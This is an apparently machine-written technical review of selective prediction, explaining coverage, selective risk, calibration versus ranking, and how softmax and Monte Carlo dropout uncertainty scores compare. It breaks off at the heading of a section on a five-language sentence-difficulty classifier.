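# Selective prediction with softmax and Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty under domain shift and scarce data

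## What abstaining does to error rates and macro F1

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a sentence to "simple" or "complex". In selective prediction, or abstention, it withholds its answer on the inputs it is least certain about and passes them to a human or a slower system. Users get fewer answers in exchange for fewer wrong ones, which makes sense where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) argue for abstention in language models that check scientific claims. Accuracy on all inputs differed only modestly between their six models, while withholding low-confidence verdicts cut the error rate substantially at moderate levels of abstention.

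A selective classifier predicts a class, scores its uncertainty about that prediction, and withholds the prediction if the score is above a cut-off. Two kinds of score dominate in practice. Softmax response is one minus the highest class probability from a single pass through a neural network, and Monte Carlo dropout scores come from repeating the pass with random units switched off. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of such methods, separates producing an uncertainty estimate from deciding what to do with it, and counts selective prediction among the decisions.

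Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. The rejection rate is the share it withholds, and the two add up to 100%. Selective risk is the error rate on the answered inputs alone. In symbols, let g(x) equal 1 if the system answers input x and 0 if it withholds, and let loss(x) equal 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Then:

coverage = average of g(x)

selective risk = average of [loss(x) × g(x)] ÷ coverage

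Plotting selective risk against coverage for every cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve. If the score carries no information about errors, the curve is flat at the classifier's overall error rate. If the score is useful, the curve drops as coverage shrinks. In a typical case from *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), a small image classifier with about 95% accuracy reaches 99.5% on the 80% of images with the highest softmax response.

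*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two optimisation problems for choosing a point on the curve. One fixes the highest tolerable selective risk and maximises coverage, and the other fixes the lowest tolerable coverage and minimises selective risk. A hospital might start from the first, while a team with a fixed budget for manual checking might start from the second.

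Researchers often summarize the whole curve by the area under it, where smaller is better, but this area depends on both the quality of the score and the accuracy of the predictor. Galil and colleagues construct two classifiers whose scores are constant and therefore useless, one with 20% accuracy and one with 80%. Their areas are 0.8 and 0.2, and the difference comes entirely from accuracy. Curves can also cross. In the same study, the image classifier EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher overall accuracy and a smaller area than ViT-B/32-SAM, yet no cut-off brings its accuracy above 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% at every coverage below one half.

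### From Chow to deep networks

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published one of the earliest treatments of abstention in 1957, for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints that paper and its 1970 sequel. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection t. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the machine should reject whenever 1 − p exceeds t. Thresholding softmax response applies the same rule, but with a network's estimates in place of the true class probabilities.

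Chow's 1970 paper derives the tradeoff between errors and rejections. If a classifier rejects inputs whose probability of error exceeds t, inputs at the cut-off have a probability t of being errors. At t = 0.1, lowering the cut-off slightly therefore rejects about nine correct answers for every error it removes. As the cut-off falls, removing each further error means rejecting more correct answers. Chow measured errors as a share of all inputs, so dividing his error rate by coverage gives selective risk.

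Chow assumed full knowledge of the underlying probabilities, whereas El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied what a learner can achieve from a finite sample. They formally defined coverage and risk, and named the "risk-coverage trade-off". They considered the case in which at least one of the rules available to the learner classifies everything correctly. If the number of rules is finite, the learner can guarantee zero errors by rejecting every input on which the rules that fit the training data disagree, and the share of inputs it answers grows with the training set. If the number is infinite, guaranteeing zero errors can require rejecting every input, as happens with linear classifiers under some data distributions.

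Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks by choosing a confidence cut-off for a network that was already trained. Their procedure sorts labelled inputs by confidence and runs a binary search over cut-offs. At each step it uses the number of mistakes among the accepted inputs to compute an upper bound on the true error rate, and it stops at a cut-off whose bound is close to the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used about 5,000 images to set the cut-off and a similar number to test it. With a target error of 2% and a 0.001 probability of the bound failing, the system answered 84.7% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong.

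The same paper contains an early comparison of softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout. The two methods produced nearly identical risk-coverage curves on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with softmax response and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout. This result concerns one version of dropout scoring, which uses the variance of the top class's output and applies dropout only in the last fully connected layer. The test images came from the same source as the training images.

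### Calibration, ranking and the cut-off

Geifman and El-Yaniv pointed out that their method needs a score only to rank predictions correctly, so the score's values need not be calibrated probabilities. Ranking and calibration are separate properties that people easily confuse, and the guarantee on the error rate depends on a third.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that prove right. Of all the predictions with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

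ECE = Σ (number in bin ÷ N) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Discriminative power is how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones. The usual measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

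Galil and colleagues show how much the two can differ, using a pair of hypothetical stock-market models. Each makes 100 predictions of whether a price will rise, fall or stay the same.

- Model A gets 95 right and attaches a confidence of 0.95 to all 100. Everything lands in one bin, where accuracy equals confidence, so ECE is 0. But the five mistakes look exactly like the right answers. ROC-AUC is 0.5, and any cut-off either accepts everything or rejects everything.
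- Model B gets 40 right, with a confidence of 0.6 on each of those and 0.4 on each of the 60 mistakes. In the upper bin accuracy is 1 against a confidence of 0.6, and in the lower bin it is 0 against 0.4. Both gaps are 0.4, so ECE is 0.4, which is dreadful. ROC-AUC is 1. An investor who ignores every prediction with a confidence below 0.5 makes 40 trades and loses on none.

Model A is still better by more than a factor of two on area under the risk-coverage curve, because it is much more accurate. It would also be the better choice if the investor had to act on every prediction.

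Real networks are less extreme, but good calibration and good ranking still don't always occur together. Across the 523 ImageNet classifiers in the study, better ranking tended to accompany better calibration, with a rank correlation of −0.44 between ROC-AUC and ECE. The correlation was −0.74 within the ResNet family but +0.76 within the XCiT family, where variants with better ranking tended to have worse calibration. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that abstention will work.

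Improving calibration may not improve the ranking of predictions either. Any correction that maps higher confidence to higher confidence leaves their order unchanged, and Rabanser (2025) concludes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. Galil and colleagues nevertheless found that temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by one fitted number before the softmax, improved ROC-AUC for most of their classifiers. The two findings are compatible because, with three or more classes, the highest probability depends on how the remaining outputs are spread, so changing the temperature can reorder two inputs. In a two-class task, such as classifying sentences as simple or complex, temperature scaling does not change the ranking by softmax response.

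ROC-AUC has its own weakness because it averages over all cut-offs, while a working system uses one. For example, if ten predictions are ranked from most to least uncertain and two are wrong, ROC-AUC is 0.75 whether the errors rank 1st and 6th or 3rd and 4th. Rejecting only the most uncertain prediction lowers the error rate from 20% to 11% in the first case but raises it to 22% in the second, because the rejected prediction was right. Rejecting the top 40% removes both errors in the second case but leaves one in the first.

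The remaining property is a cut-off that stays valid on new data. Suppose a cut-off of 0.30 rejects 10% of predictions on familiar data, and on data from a new source every uncertainty is 0.15 higher. The order of the predictions and the ROC-AUC stay the same, but the old cut-off may now reject half of the inputs. The guarantee of Geifman and El-Yaniv holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled set used to choose the cut-off. Many experiments avoid this problem by rejecting a fixed percentage of a test set, but that requires the scores of the whole set in advance, which a system that receives its inputs one at a time doesn't have.

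### The error rate after rejection

How much abstention improves accuracy depends on three numbers: the overall error rate E, the rejection rate r, and the share e of errors among the rejected items. Out of N inputs the classifier gets EN wrong. Rejection removes rN inputs, and erN of those are mistakes. That leaves (E − re)N mistakes among (1 − r)N answered inputs, so:

error rate after rejection = (E − re) ÷ (1 − r)

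Subtracting this from E gives the improvement, r(e − E) ÷ (1 − r), which is positive only if e exceeds E. Rejecting inputs at random makes e equal to E on average, so it reduces coverage without changing the expected error rate. If a score rejects so many correct predictions that e falls below E, the error rate rises.

If a classifier with error rate E = 0.18 rejects 10% of its inputs, and 40% of those are errors, the error rate on the remaining inputs is (0.18 − 0.04) ÷ 0.9 = 0.156, and accuracy rises from 0.82 to 0.844. A perfect uncertainty ranking would have rejected only errors and raised accuracy to 0.911, so this classifier achieves a little over a quarter of the possible gain.

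If the same system runs under harder conditions, with E = 0.32 and e = 0.44, abstaining raises accuracy only from 0.68 to about 0.693, even though the rejected predictions contain more errors than before. The gain is smaller because the gap between e and E has shrunk from 22 points to 12. Domain shift and low-resource settings both tend to raise E. Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, such as encyclopedia articles in training and news reports afterwards. A low-resource setting is one with little labelled data for a task or little text for a language. In both, the rejected predictions must have a higher error rate than before for abstaining to give the same benefit.

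The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the error rate among rejected images from coverage and selective risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 6.46% at full coverage. Their figures imply that it had misclassified about 44% of the rejected images when it rejected 4% of all images, 34% when it rejected 15%, and 27% when it rejected 21%. Chow's analysis predicts this decline. The estimates are approximate because the 6.46% refers to the full validation set and the other figures to half of it. At the 21% rejection rate, the error rate on answered images was below 1%, and the network had classified nearly three in four of the rejected images correctly.

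### Macro F1 and the class mix of the rejected items

Accuracy lets a common class drown out a rare one. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. For a single class, let T be the number of its members that the classifier labels correctly, and let W be the number of mistakes that involve the class, either members it missed or outsiders it let in. Then:

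F1 = 2T ÷ (2T + W)

In an example with 100 sentences, 70 simple and 30 complex, the classifier gets 63 of the simple ones and 21 of the complex ones right. With only two classes, each of the 16 mistakes involves both, so W is 16 for each class. F1 is 126 ÷ 142 = 0.887 for simple sentences and 42 ÷ 58 = 0.724 for complex ones, and macro F1 is 0.806. The table shows the results of several ways of rejecting sentences, with every measure recomputed on the remaining sentences.

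| Rejected sentences | Accuracy | F1, simple | F1, complex | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.840 | 0.887 | 0.724 | 0.806 |
| 5 simple (2 errors) and 5 complex (2 errors) | 0.867 | 0.909 | 0.750 | 0.830 |
| 10 complex (3 errors) | 0.856 | 0.906 | 0.683 | 0.795 |
| 10 simple (3 errors) | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.764 | 0.830 |
| All 30 complex (9 errors) | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0 | 0.474 |

Rejecting ten complex sentences has the same effect on accuracy as rejecting ten simple ones, because each removes three errors and seven correct answers. However, rejecting the complex sentences lowers macro F1 to about 0.795, while rejecting the simple ones raises it to about 0.830.

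This happens because the F1 of a class depends only on the ratio of W, the mistakes involving that class, to T, its correct answers. Rejection raises F1 if it removes a larger fraction of W than of T. Rejecting ten complex sentences removes 3 of the 16 mistakes (19%) but 7 of the 21 correct complex answers (33%), so the F1 of the complex class drops. The simple class keeps all 63 of its correct answers, and its F1 rises slightly. If the seven correct answers come from the simple class instead, they are only 11% of its total, and F1 rises for both classes. Losing a correct answer lowers F1 more for a rare class because it has fewer of them.

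The usual measures of a score do not reveal this danger. In the third row of the table, 30% of the rejected complex sentences are errors, the same as the error rate for all complex sentences. A score that only detected complex sentences, without distinguishing the classifier's errors among them, would be expected to give the same result. Accuracy would still improve, because the classifier gets complex sentences wrong more often than average. Such a score would also have a ROC-AUC of 0.66 on these data, well above chance. In the last row, rejecting every complex sentence raises accuracy to 0.90, but macro F1 collapses.

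Such losses also occur with real data. In one set of Catalan results in *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), rejecting 5% of the inputs lowered macro F1 on average when they were chosen by softmax response, but raised it when they were chosen by sampled maximum probability. The latter score is the highest class probability after averaging over the Monte Carlo dropout passes. The standard deviations were about as large as the changes, so these results are weak evidence for preferring either score at that rejection rate.

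## How softmax and Monte Carlo dropout score uncertainty

The last layer of a neural classifier outputs one raw number for each class, called a logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a sentence has a logit of 2.0 for "simple" and 0.5 for "complex", softmax gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. Adding the same number to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, so with two classes they depend only on the difference between the logits, here 1.5.

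### Scores from a single pass

Let p_k be the probability of class k. The two usual scores from one pass are:

softmax response = 1 − max_k p_k

predictive entropy = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Softmax response uses only the highest class probability, while entropy uses the probabilities of all classes. Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C, if C classes share it equally. For two classes, the maximum is 0.693 nats, where the nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) divide entropy by log C so that it always runs from 0 to 1.

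With three or more classes, softmax response and entropy can disagree about which of two inputs is more uncertain. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and another has 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225. Softmax response is higher for the first input (0.50 against 0.45), but entropy is higher for the second (1.00 against 0.69 nats).

With two classes, softmax response (one minus the higher probability) and entropy rank inputs in the same order when both are computed from the same probabilities. If the higher probability is p, entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and its slope is log[(1 − p) ÷ p]. The slope is negative whenever p is above one half, so entropy, like softmax response, falls as p rises. The two scores therefore produce the same ROC-AUC and the same risk-coverage curve, and researchers who report both have tested only one ranking. Only the numerical cut-offs differ.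 For example, when p is 0.90, softmax response is 0.10 and entropy is 0.325 nats.

In *Knowing When to Answer*, Tran, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that no score ranks predictions better than softmax response if the highest probability equals the true chance of a correct answer for every individual input. Ordinary calibration is a much weaker condition because it only concerns averages over many inputs. The networks in their experiments were far from the ideal. One answered more than 77% of questions about videos with sound correctly, but using softmax response as the score, it could answer only about 14% of the questions while keeping its error rate at 1%.

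### Why a high probability can be wrong

Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that modern networks tend to be overconfident, meaning that they assign their predictions higher probabilities than the share that are correct. Laves and colleagues trace this to the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Even after the network classifies a training example correctly, larger logits still reduce the loss. With two classes, raising the difference between the logits from 2 to 4 cuts the loss on a correctly classified example from 0.127 to 0.018, though the predicted class stays the same.

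If this inflated every probability in the same way, the ranking would not change. Inputs far from the training data are a worse problem, because a network may be more confident on them than on familiar inputs. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made of weighted sums and ReLUs divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. A straight line from any input therefore eventually crosses its last boundary between regions. Beyond that point, the logits change at a constant rate, so the gap between the top logit and the others grows in proportion to the distance, except in the special case where two logits grow equally fast. With two classes and a gap that grows by 1 per step, the top probability is 0.73 after one step,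 0.88 after two, 0.993 after five and above 0.9999 after ten. The probability rises this way even if there is no training data in that direction. Hein and colleagues published a proof of this in 2019.

The proof applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, and the transformer networks that usually classify text rescale their internal values at every layer. The result is therefore a warning about what can happen with softmax, and it can't be used to predict how confident a text classifier will be on an unfamiliar news report.

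Temperature scaling addresses overconfidence on familiar data. If T is the positive number that divides the logits, the softmax becomes:

probability of class k = exp(z_k ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j ÷ T)

Developers choose T after training by minimising the same negative logarithm on a separate set of labelled examples. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. T does not change which class has the highest logit, so the predictions stay the same. A fixed T also does not prevent overconfidence far from the data. With T = 2, the probability in the example above still reaches 0.993, but after ten steps instead of five.

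With two classes, the top probability is 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−d ÷ T)], which increases with the gap d between the logits for every T. That is why the ranking stays fixed. With three classes it can change:

| Logits | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 0.731 | 0.620 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.576 |

The input in the upper row is more uncertain than the one in the lower row at T = 1, but less uncertain at T = 2. Raising T moves some probability to every rival class, and the lower input has two close rivals while the upper has only one. Tran and colleagues leave temperature scaling out of their comparison because they say it preserves the ranking, which is true for two classes but not for the many possible answers in their task.

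### Repeating the pass with dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. On each training pass it sets a random selection of units to zero, and engineers normally switch it off once training is over. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

1. Train a network that contains dropout layers, with a fixed probability of dropping each unit (the dropout rate).
2. Keep dropout on after training, and run the same input through the network T times with a new random selection of units each time. From here on, T is the number of passes.
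3. Average the T probabilities for each class, and predict the class with the highest average.
4. Compute an uncertainty score from the average, or from how much the passes differ.

Let p_t(k) be the probability of class k on pass t, and m(k) the average of these over all passes. Four scores are in common use:

sampled maximum probability = 1 − max_k m(k)

entropy of the average = −Σ_k m(k) log m(k)

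probability variance = average over classes and passes of [p_t(k) − m(k)]²

BALD = entropy of the average − average of the entropies of the single passes

BALD stands for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement". Active learning means choosing which unlabelled examples a person should label next, and BALD favours those for which the passes give conflicting predictions.

Three inputs to a two-class classifier show how the scores differ. The numbers are the probabilities of the predicted class on four passes. The prediction for input C is wrong.

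| | A | B | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.99, 0.95, 0.50, 0.36 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Sampled maximum probability | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Entropy of the average (nats) | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.056 |
| Average entropy of the passes (nats) | 0.611 | 0.400 | 0.056 |
| Probability variance | 0 | 0.076 | 0 |
| BALD (nats) | 0 | 0.211 | 0 |

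Sampled maximum probability and the entropy of the average depend only on the average prediction, so they cannot separate A from B. With two classes, they also rank inputs identically, as with a single pass. Variance and BALD separate A from B clearly but give A the same score as C. No score marks C as uncertain, because all four passes are confident and agree. To reject C, a system would need other information, such as how far C's internal representation is from the training data.

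Four passes are too few in practice. The probabilities for B vary so much that their average has a standard error of about 0.16. A second run of four passes might well produce an average of 0.55 or 0.85. A hundred passes with a similar spread would reduce the standard error to about 0.03.

Researchers often explain the difference between A and B using two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, such as a sentence that half of all readers would call complex, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, for example because it lacked training sentences from legal documents, and more data can reduce it. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is usually read as measuring both kinds together, and the average entropy of the single passes as measuring aleatoric uncertainty. BALD, the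 difference between these two entropies, is read as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, as is probability variance. On this reading, A is ambiguous, while about a third of B's entropy is epistemic.

The split is useful for active learning, because labelling a highly ambiguous example teaches a model little. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) used such a split to find informative examples in data with complicated noise. The split is less obviously useful for abstention, because ambiguity also causes errors. An input with a probability of 0.50 on every pass has a BALD of 0, so a system that rejects by BALD would answer it before almost any other input and be wrong about half the time. If the averages in the table are calibrated, the predictions for A and B are equally likely to be wrong, so there is no reason to reject B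 first. Disagreement between passes helps only if it identifies inputs on which the average is too confident.

Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between noise and ignorance a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either, depending on the features and the type of model. For example, a sentence that is ambiguous when a classifier processes it alone may be clear when the input includes the surrounding paragraph.

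When there are several passes, Laves and colleagues divide the logits of each pass by the temperature and then average the probabilities. This can change which inputs rank as more uncertain, even with two classes. Inputs A and B tie at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, their average probabilities are 0.60 and 0.66, so A is more uncertain. At 0.5, they are 0.84 and 0.68, so B is more uncertain. In experiments on small photographs and house numbers, Laves and colleagues found that dropout uncertainty was poorly calibrated before this scaling, despite the averaging over passes, and considerably better calibrated after it.

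### The argument for dropout as Bayesian averaging

The theoretical case for the method comes from Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML the following year. They object to treating softmax outputs as a measure of a model's confidence. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and these settings may give very different predictions far from the data. A single trained network supplies only one of those predictions. The Bayesian remedy is to start with a prior distribution over weights w, update it with the data to get a posterior distribution, and average the predictions:

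p(class | input, data) = ∫ p(class | input, w) × p(w | data) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q, which consists of one learned set of weights with random units switched off. They then look for the q that is closest to the posterior in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This amounts to minimising:

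−Σ_n ∫ q(w) log p(y_n | x_n, w) dw + KL(q, prior)

Here x_n is a training input and y_n is its label. If we approximate each integral with one random draw of units, the first term is the ordinary loss of a network in training with dropout. The second term is approximately a penalty on the squared size of the weights, known as weight decay. On this account, training a network with dropout and weight decay already fits q, and every later pass with dropout on is a draw from q. The average over passes then approximates the integral. The method requires no change to the network or its training, which helps explain its popularity.

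Gal and Ghahramani illustrated Monte Carlo dropout with about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. Far beyond the end of the record, a network with dropout off predicted an implausible value and gave no indication of uncertainty. With dropout on, the average prediction was just as implausible, but in a network with ReLU units, the predictions from different passes spread further apart as the distance from the data grew. The spread stayed bounded with tanh units, whose outputs cannot exceed 1, so it depends on the architecture as well as the data.

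In classification, a growing spread between dropout passes does not guarantee a high uncertainty score. Each dropout pass through a ReLU network uses a smaller ReLU network, whose probabilities approach 0 or 1 far enough from the data. The average probability for a class therefore approaches the share of passes that favour it. If 70% of the passes favour one class, the average is a sensible 0.70. If all of them do, the average approaches 1 and the result resembles that for input C.

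### Objections and replies

A posterior distribution should narrow as evidence accumulates. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of predictions across dropout passes need not narrow, and *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) states a version of this objection as a lemma. If every training example is copied a hundred times, and the copies are counted as new evidence, the exact Bayesian posterior becomes much narrower. The dropout objective is an average over examples plus a penalty on the weights. Copying changes neither term, so the best weights and the spread stay the same. The paper calls the lemma "somewhat contrived", but the reason behind it applies generally, since the dropout rate is a chosen setting that does not depend on the data.

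In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the weight penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows, so following the derivation would mean weakening the penalty after copying the data. This would not obviously reduce the spread, because a weaker penalty allows larger weights, and larger weights increase the spread at a fixed dropout rate.

Gal, Hron and Kendall offer a better reply in *Concrete Dropout*. They agree that the dropout rate must fall towards zero as data accumulate, and they developed a way to learn it during training. On points scattered around a straight line, the learned rates fell from about 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the predictions varied less between passes. This answers the objection for people who learn the rate this way, but most users keep whatever rate gave good accuracy. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which used Monte Carlo dropout to predict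 how volunteers would describe galaxies, notes that higher dropout rates produce higher uncertainties on average. A cut-off chosen at one rate may therefore not suit another.

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) call Monte Carlo dropout "essentially non-Bayesian". In their analysis, dropout either keeps each of P weights at its learned value or sets it to zero, so it can produce at most 2^P different models. They built a regression problem with ten weights, drew the true weights at random, and listed all 1,024 models that dropout could produce. None was the true model, so dropout gave the true model zero probability. The exact posterior had a single smooth peak, whereas dropout always produced many separate spikes whose positions were unrelated to the uncertainty in the data.

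The zero probability is less damaging than it sounds, because any finite collection of trained networks has the same property and can still make good predictions and rank its errors well. The misplaced spikes are a more serious problem, because they make the disagreement between passes reflect the design of dropout rather than the uncertainty that remains given the data. Le Folgoc and colleagues also suggest interpreting dropout as a change to the prior that favours weights of exactly zero. Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, contains a similar interpretation, so the two sides disagree less than the word "non-Bayesian" suggests. Their remaining disagreement is about how well dropout approximates the posterior under that prior.

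The derivation also has a gap. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) points out that KL divergence is undefined when one distribution puts all its probability on a set of points to which the other assigns none, as happens with dropout. The paper proposes a replacement measure and shows that the workarounds in the earlier papers lead to it as a limiting case. This gives the training objective a coherent meaning but does not show that the resulting uncertainties are accurate.

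Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested the accuracy of dropout's uncertainty estimates by fitting a curve to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points with a gap in the middle. They compared dropout with two Bayesian methods that are practical on small problems. The uncertainty of both Bayesian methods increased in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the spread of the dropout passes stayed roughly constant everywhere. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points around a hole, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but its variance there was no higher than elsewhere.

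If dropout acts independently on each unit in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the spread inside a gap in the data cannot exceed the larger of the spreads at the gap's edges, whatever the training data. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so its variance is proportional to Σ_i v_i² h_i(x)², where h_i(x) is the value of unit i for input x and v_i is its outgoing weight. Each squared term is a convex function of the input, so the sum is convex too, and a convex function is never higher between two points than at the higher of them. This proof does not cover the networks in the experiment, which had two hidden layers, but they behaved in much the same way. Beyond the ends of the data the spread can grow, as it did for carbon dioxide. Djupskås and colleagues tested only a short distance beyond their data, which may be why they saw no growth.

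These tests used tiny networks on regression problems, and the paper says more experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method. The criticism still matters for domain shift, where dropout is supposed to help most. If disagreement between passes does not rise on unfamiliar inputs, variance and BALD lose their main advantage over a single softmax. The theory cannot settle which score is best for abstention, because an imperfect approximation to a posterior may still rank errors well, and a perfect one could rank them badly if its assumptions were wrong.

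### Other sources of repeated predictions

A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the predictions. The same formulas for sampled maximum probability, entropy, variance and BALD apply, with each network taking the place of a dropout pass. Dropout passes all use one set of learned weights, whereas the members of an ensemble can learn quite different solutions. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled dropout networks from several training runs, the runs agreed near the data but disagreed farther away, so the pooled uncertainty widened in the gap much as it did with the Bayesian methods.

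Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the best method in their survey and attribute the ensembles' performance to the variety of solutions they combine. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argue that ensembles also approximate the Bayesian average, although they are often presented as a non-Bayesian alternative to dropout. The drawback of ensembles is the computation they need, since an ensemble of five requires five training runs as well as five passes per input.

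Uncertainty can also be scored by keeping the network fixed and varying the input. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation, blur or added noise. They scored how often the predicted class stayed the same and how much its probability changed. In 201 evaluations on ordinary test images, this score was worse at detecting errors than the softmax probability in every family of models. For one family, image networks with frozen main layers, its ROC-AUC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

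Their explanation starts from the margin, the gap between the two highest logits. For the predicted class to change, the logits must move far enough to close that gap, so:

margin ≤ √2 × size of the movement in the logits

Predictions with small margins flip easily, but a single softmax pass is enough to identify them. Repeated dropout passes can add information only if wrong predictions move more than right ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh found that, among predictions with similar margins, how much a prediction moved predicted errors with a ROC-AUC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

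The repeated passes did better when the softmax output was misleading. They beat the margin on photographs with added noise, but not under other kinds of shift. They also separated ordinary images from ones that an attacker had subtly altered to cause errors, with a ROC-AUC of 0.83. The softmax probability scored 0.37, worse than guessing, because the altered images tended to get higher confidence than the ordinary ones.

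Kalita and Singh did not test dropout, but their inequality compares two sets of logits and holds whatever caused the difference between them, including randomly dropped units. The same condition therefore applies to Monte Carlo dropout. Changes of predicted class between passes add information only if they are more common among errors than among correct predictions with the same margin. That may be true of dropout even though it was not true of small rotations and blurs, and it is more likely to matter on shifted data than on familiar data.

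### What the methods require

Softmax response needs only the class probabilities, so it works even if the classifier runs on someone else's computer. Monte Carlo dropout needs a network with dropout layers and the ability to run it with dropout switched on. Dropout can be added to a network trained without it, but each pass may be less accurate because the weights have not adapted to missing units. The theoretical argument for Monte Carlo dropout also no longer applies, because it depends on training with dropout.

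Other sources of randomness in training can replace dropout. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) randomly skip whole blocks of layers instead of single units. This suits networks with shortcut connections around each block. On object detection in photographs, the method gave slightly better calibration and ranking of uncertain predictions than Monte Carlo dropout. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation has the same problem with KL divergence, and call the usual training procedure a practical substitute for the Bayesian objective.

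These requirements are often hard to meet with large language models. Some developers train them without dropout, and people who can use a model only through an online service cannot switch off its units. Recent work on abstention in language models mostly relies on other signals. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several: the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, the model's own estimate of whether the answer is true, agreement between repeated answers, and small classifiers that predict correctness from the model's internal activations. The word probabilities are the most similar to softmax response. The classifiers, like dropout, require access to the model's internals.

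Asking a language model the same question repeatedly resembles Monte Carlo dropout, but the weights stay fixed and the answers vary because the model draws different words from the same probabilities. If the task is to output a single label, a hundred repeated answers only estimate a probability that one pass gives directly. Repetition is more useful for longer answers, because a model can word one answer in many ways, each with a low probability. The semantic entropy method therefore measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

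Zhang and colleagues compared these signals on three language models and three sets of factual questions, always withholding the same share of answers. When they used word probabilities, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong on average. When they used semantic entropy, 85% were wrong, about the same as for a model trained specifically to abstain. This improvement concerns the meaning of free-form answers, so it does not imply that dropout passes would improve on softmax response in a classifier with fixed labels.

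## Sentence difficulty in five languages: which scores are calibrated and which find the errors

*To Predict or Not to Predict?*, which Nouran Khallaf and Serge Sharoff presented at the language-resources conference LREC in May 2026, compares softmax and Monte Carlo dropout scores on a classifier that labels sentences as simple or complex. Unlike sorting texts by topic, this task depends on how a sentence is written.

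Khallaf and Sharoff claim in their abstract that Monte Carlo dropout gives more robust calibration, stable decision thresholds and greater discriminative power. Their results on familiar data support the calibration claim for only some of the dropout scores, and mostly go against the claim about discriminative power. They did not test whether the thresholds are stable in the sense that matters to a working system.

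### The classifier and its data

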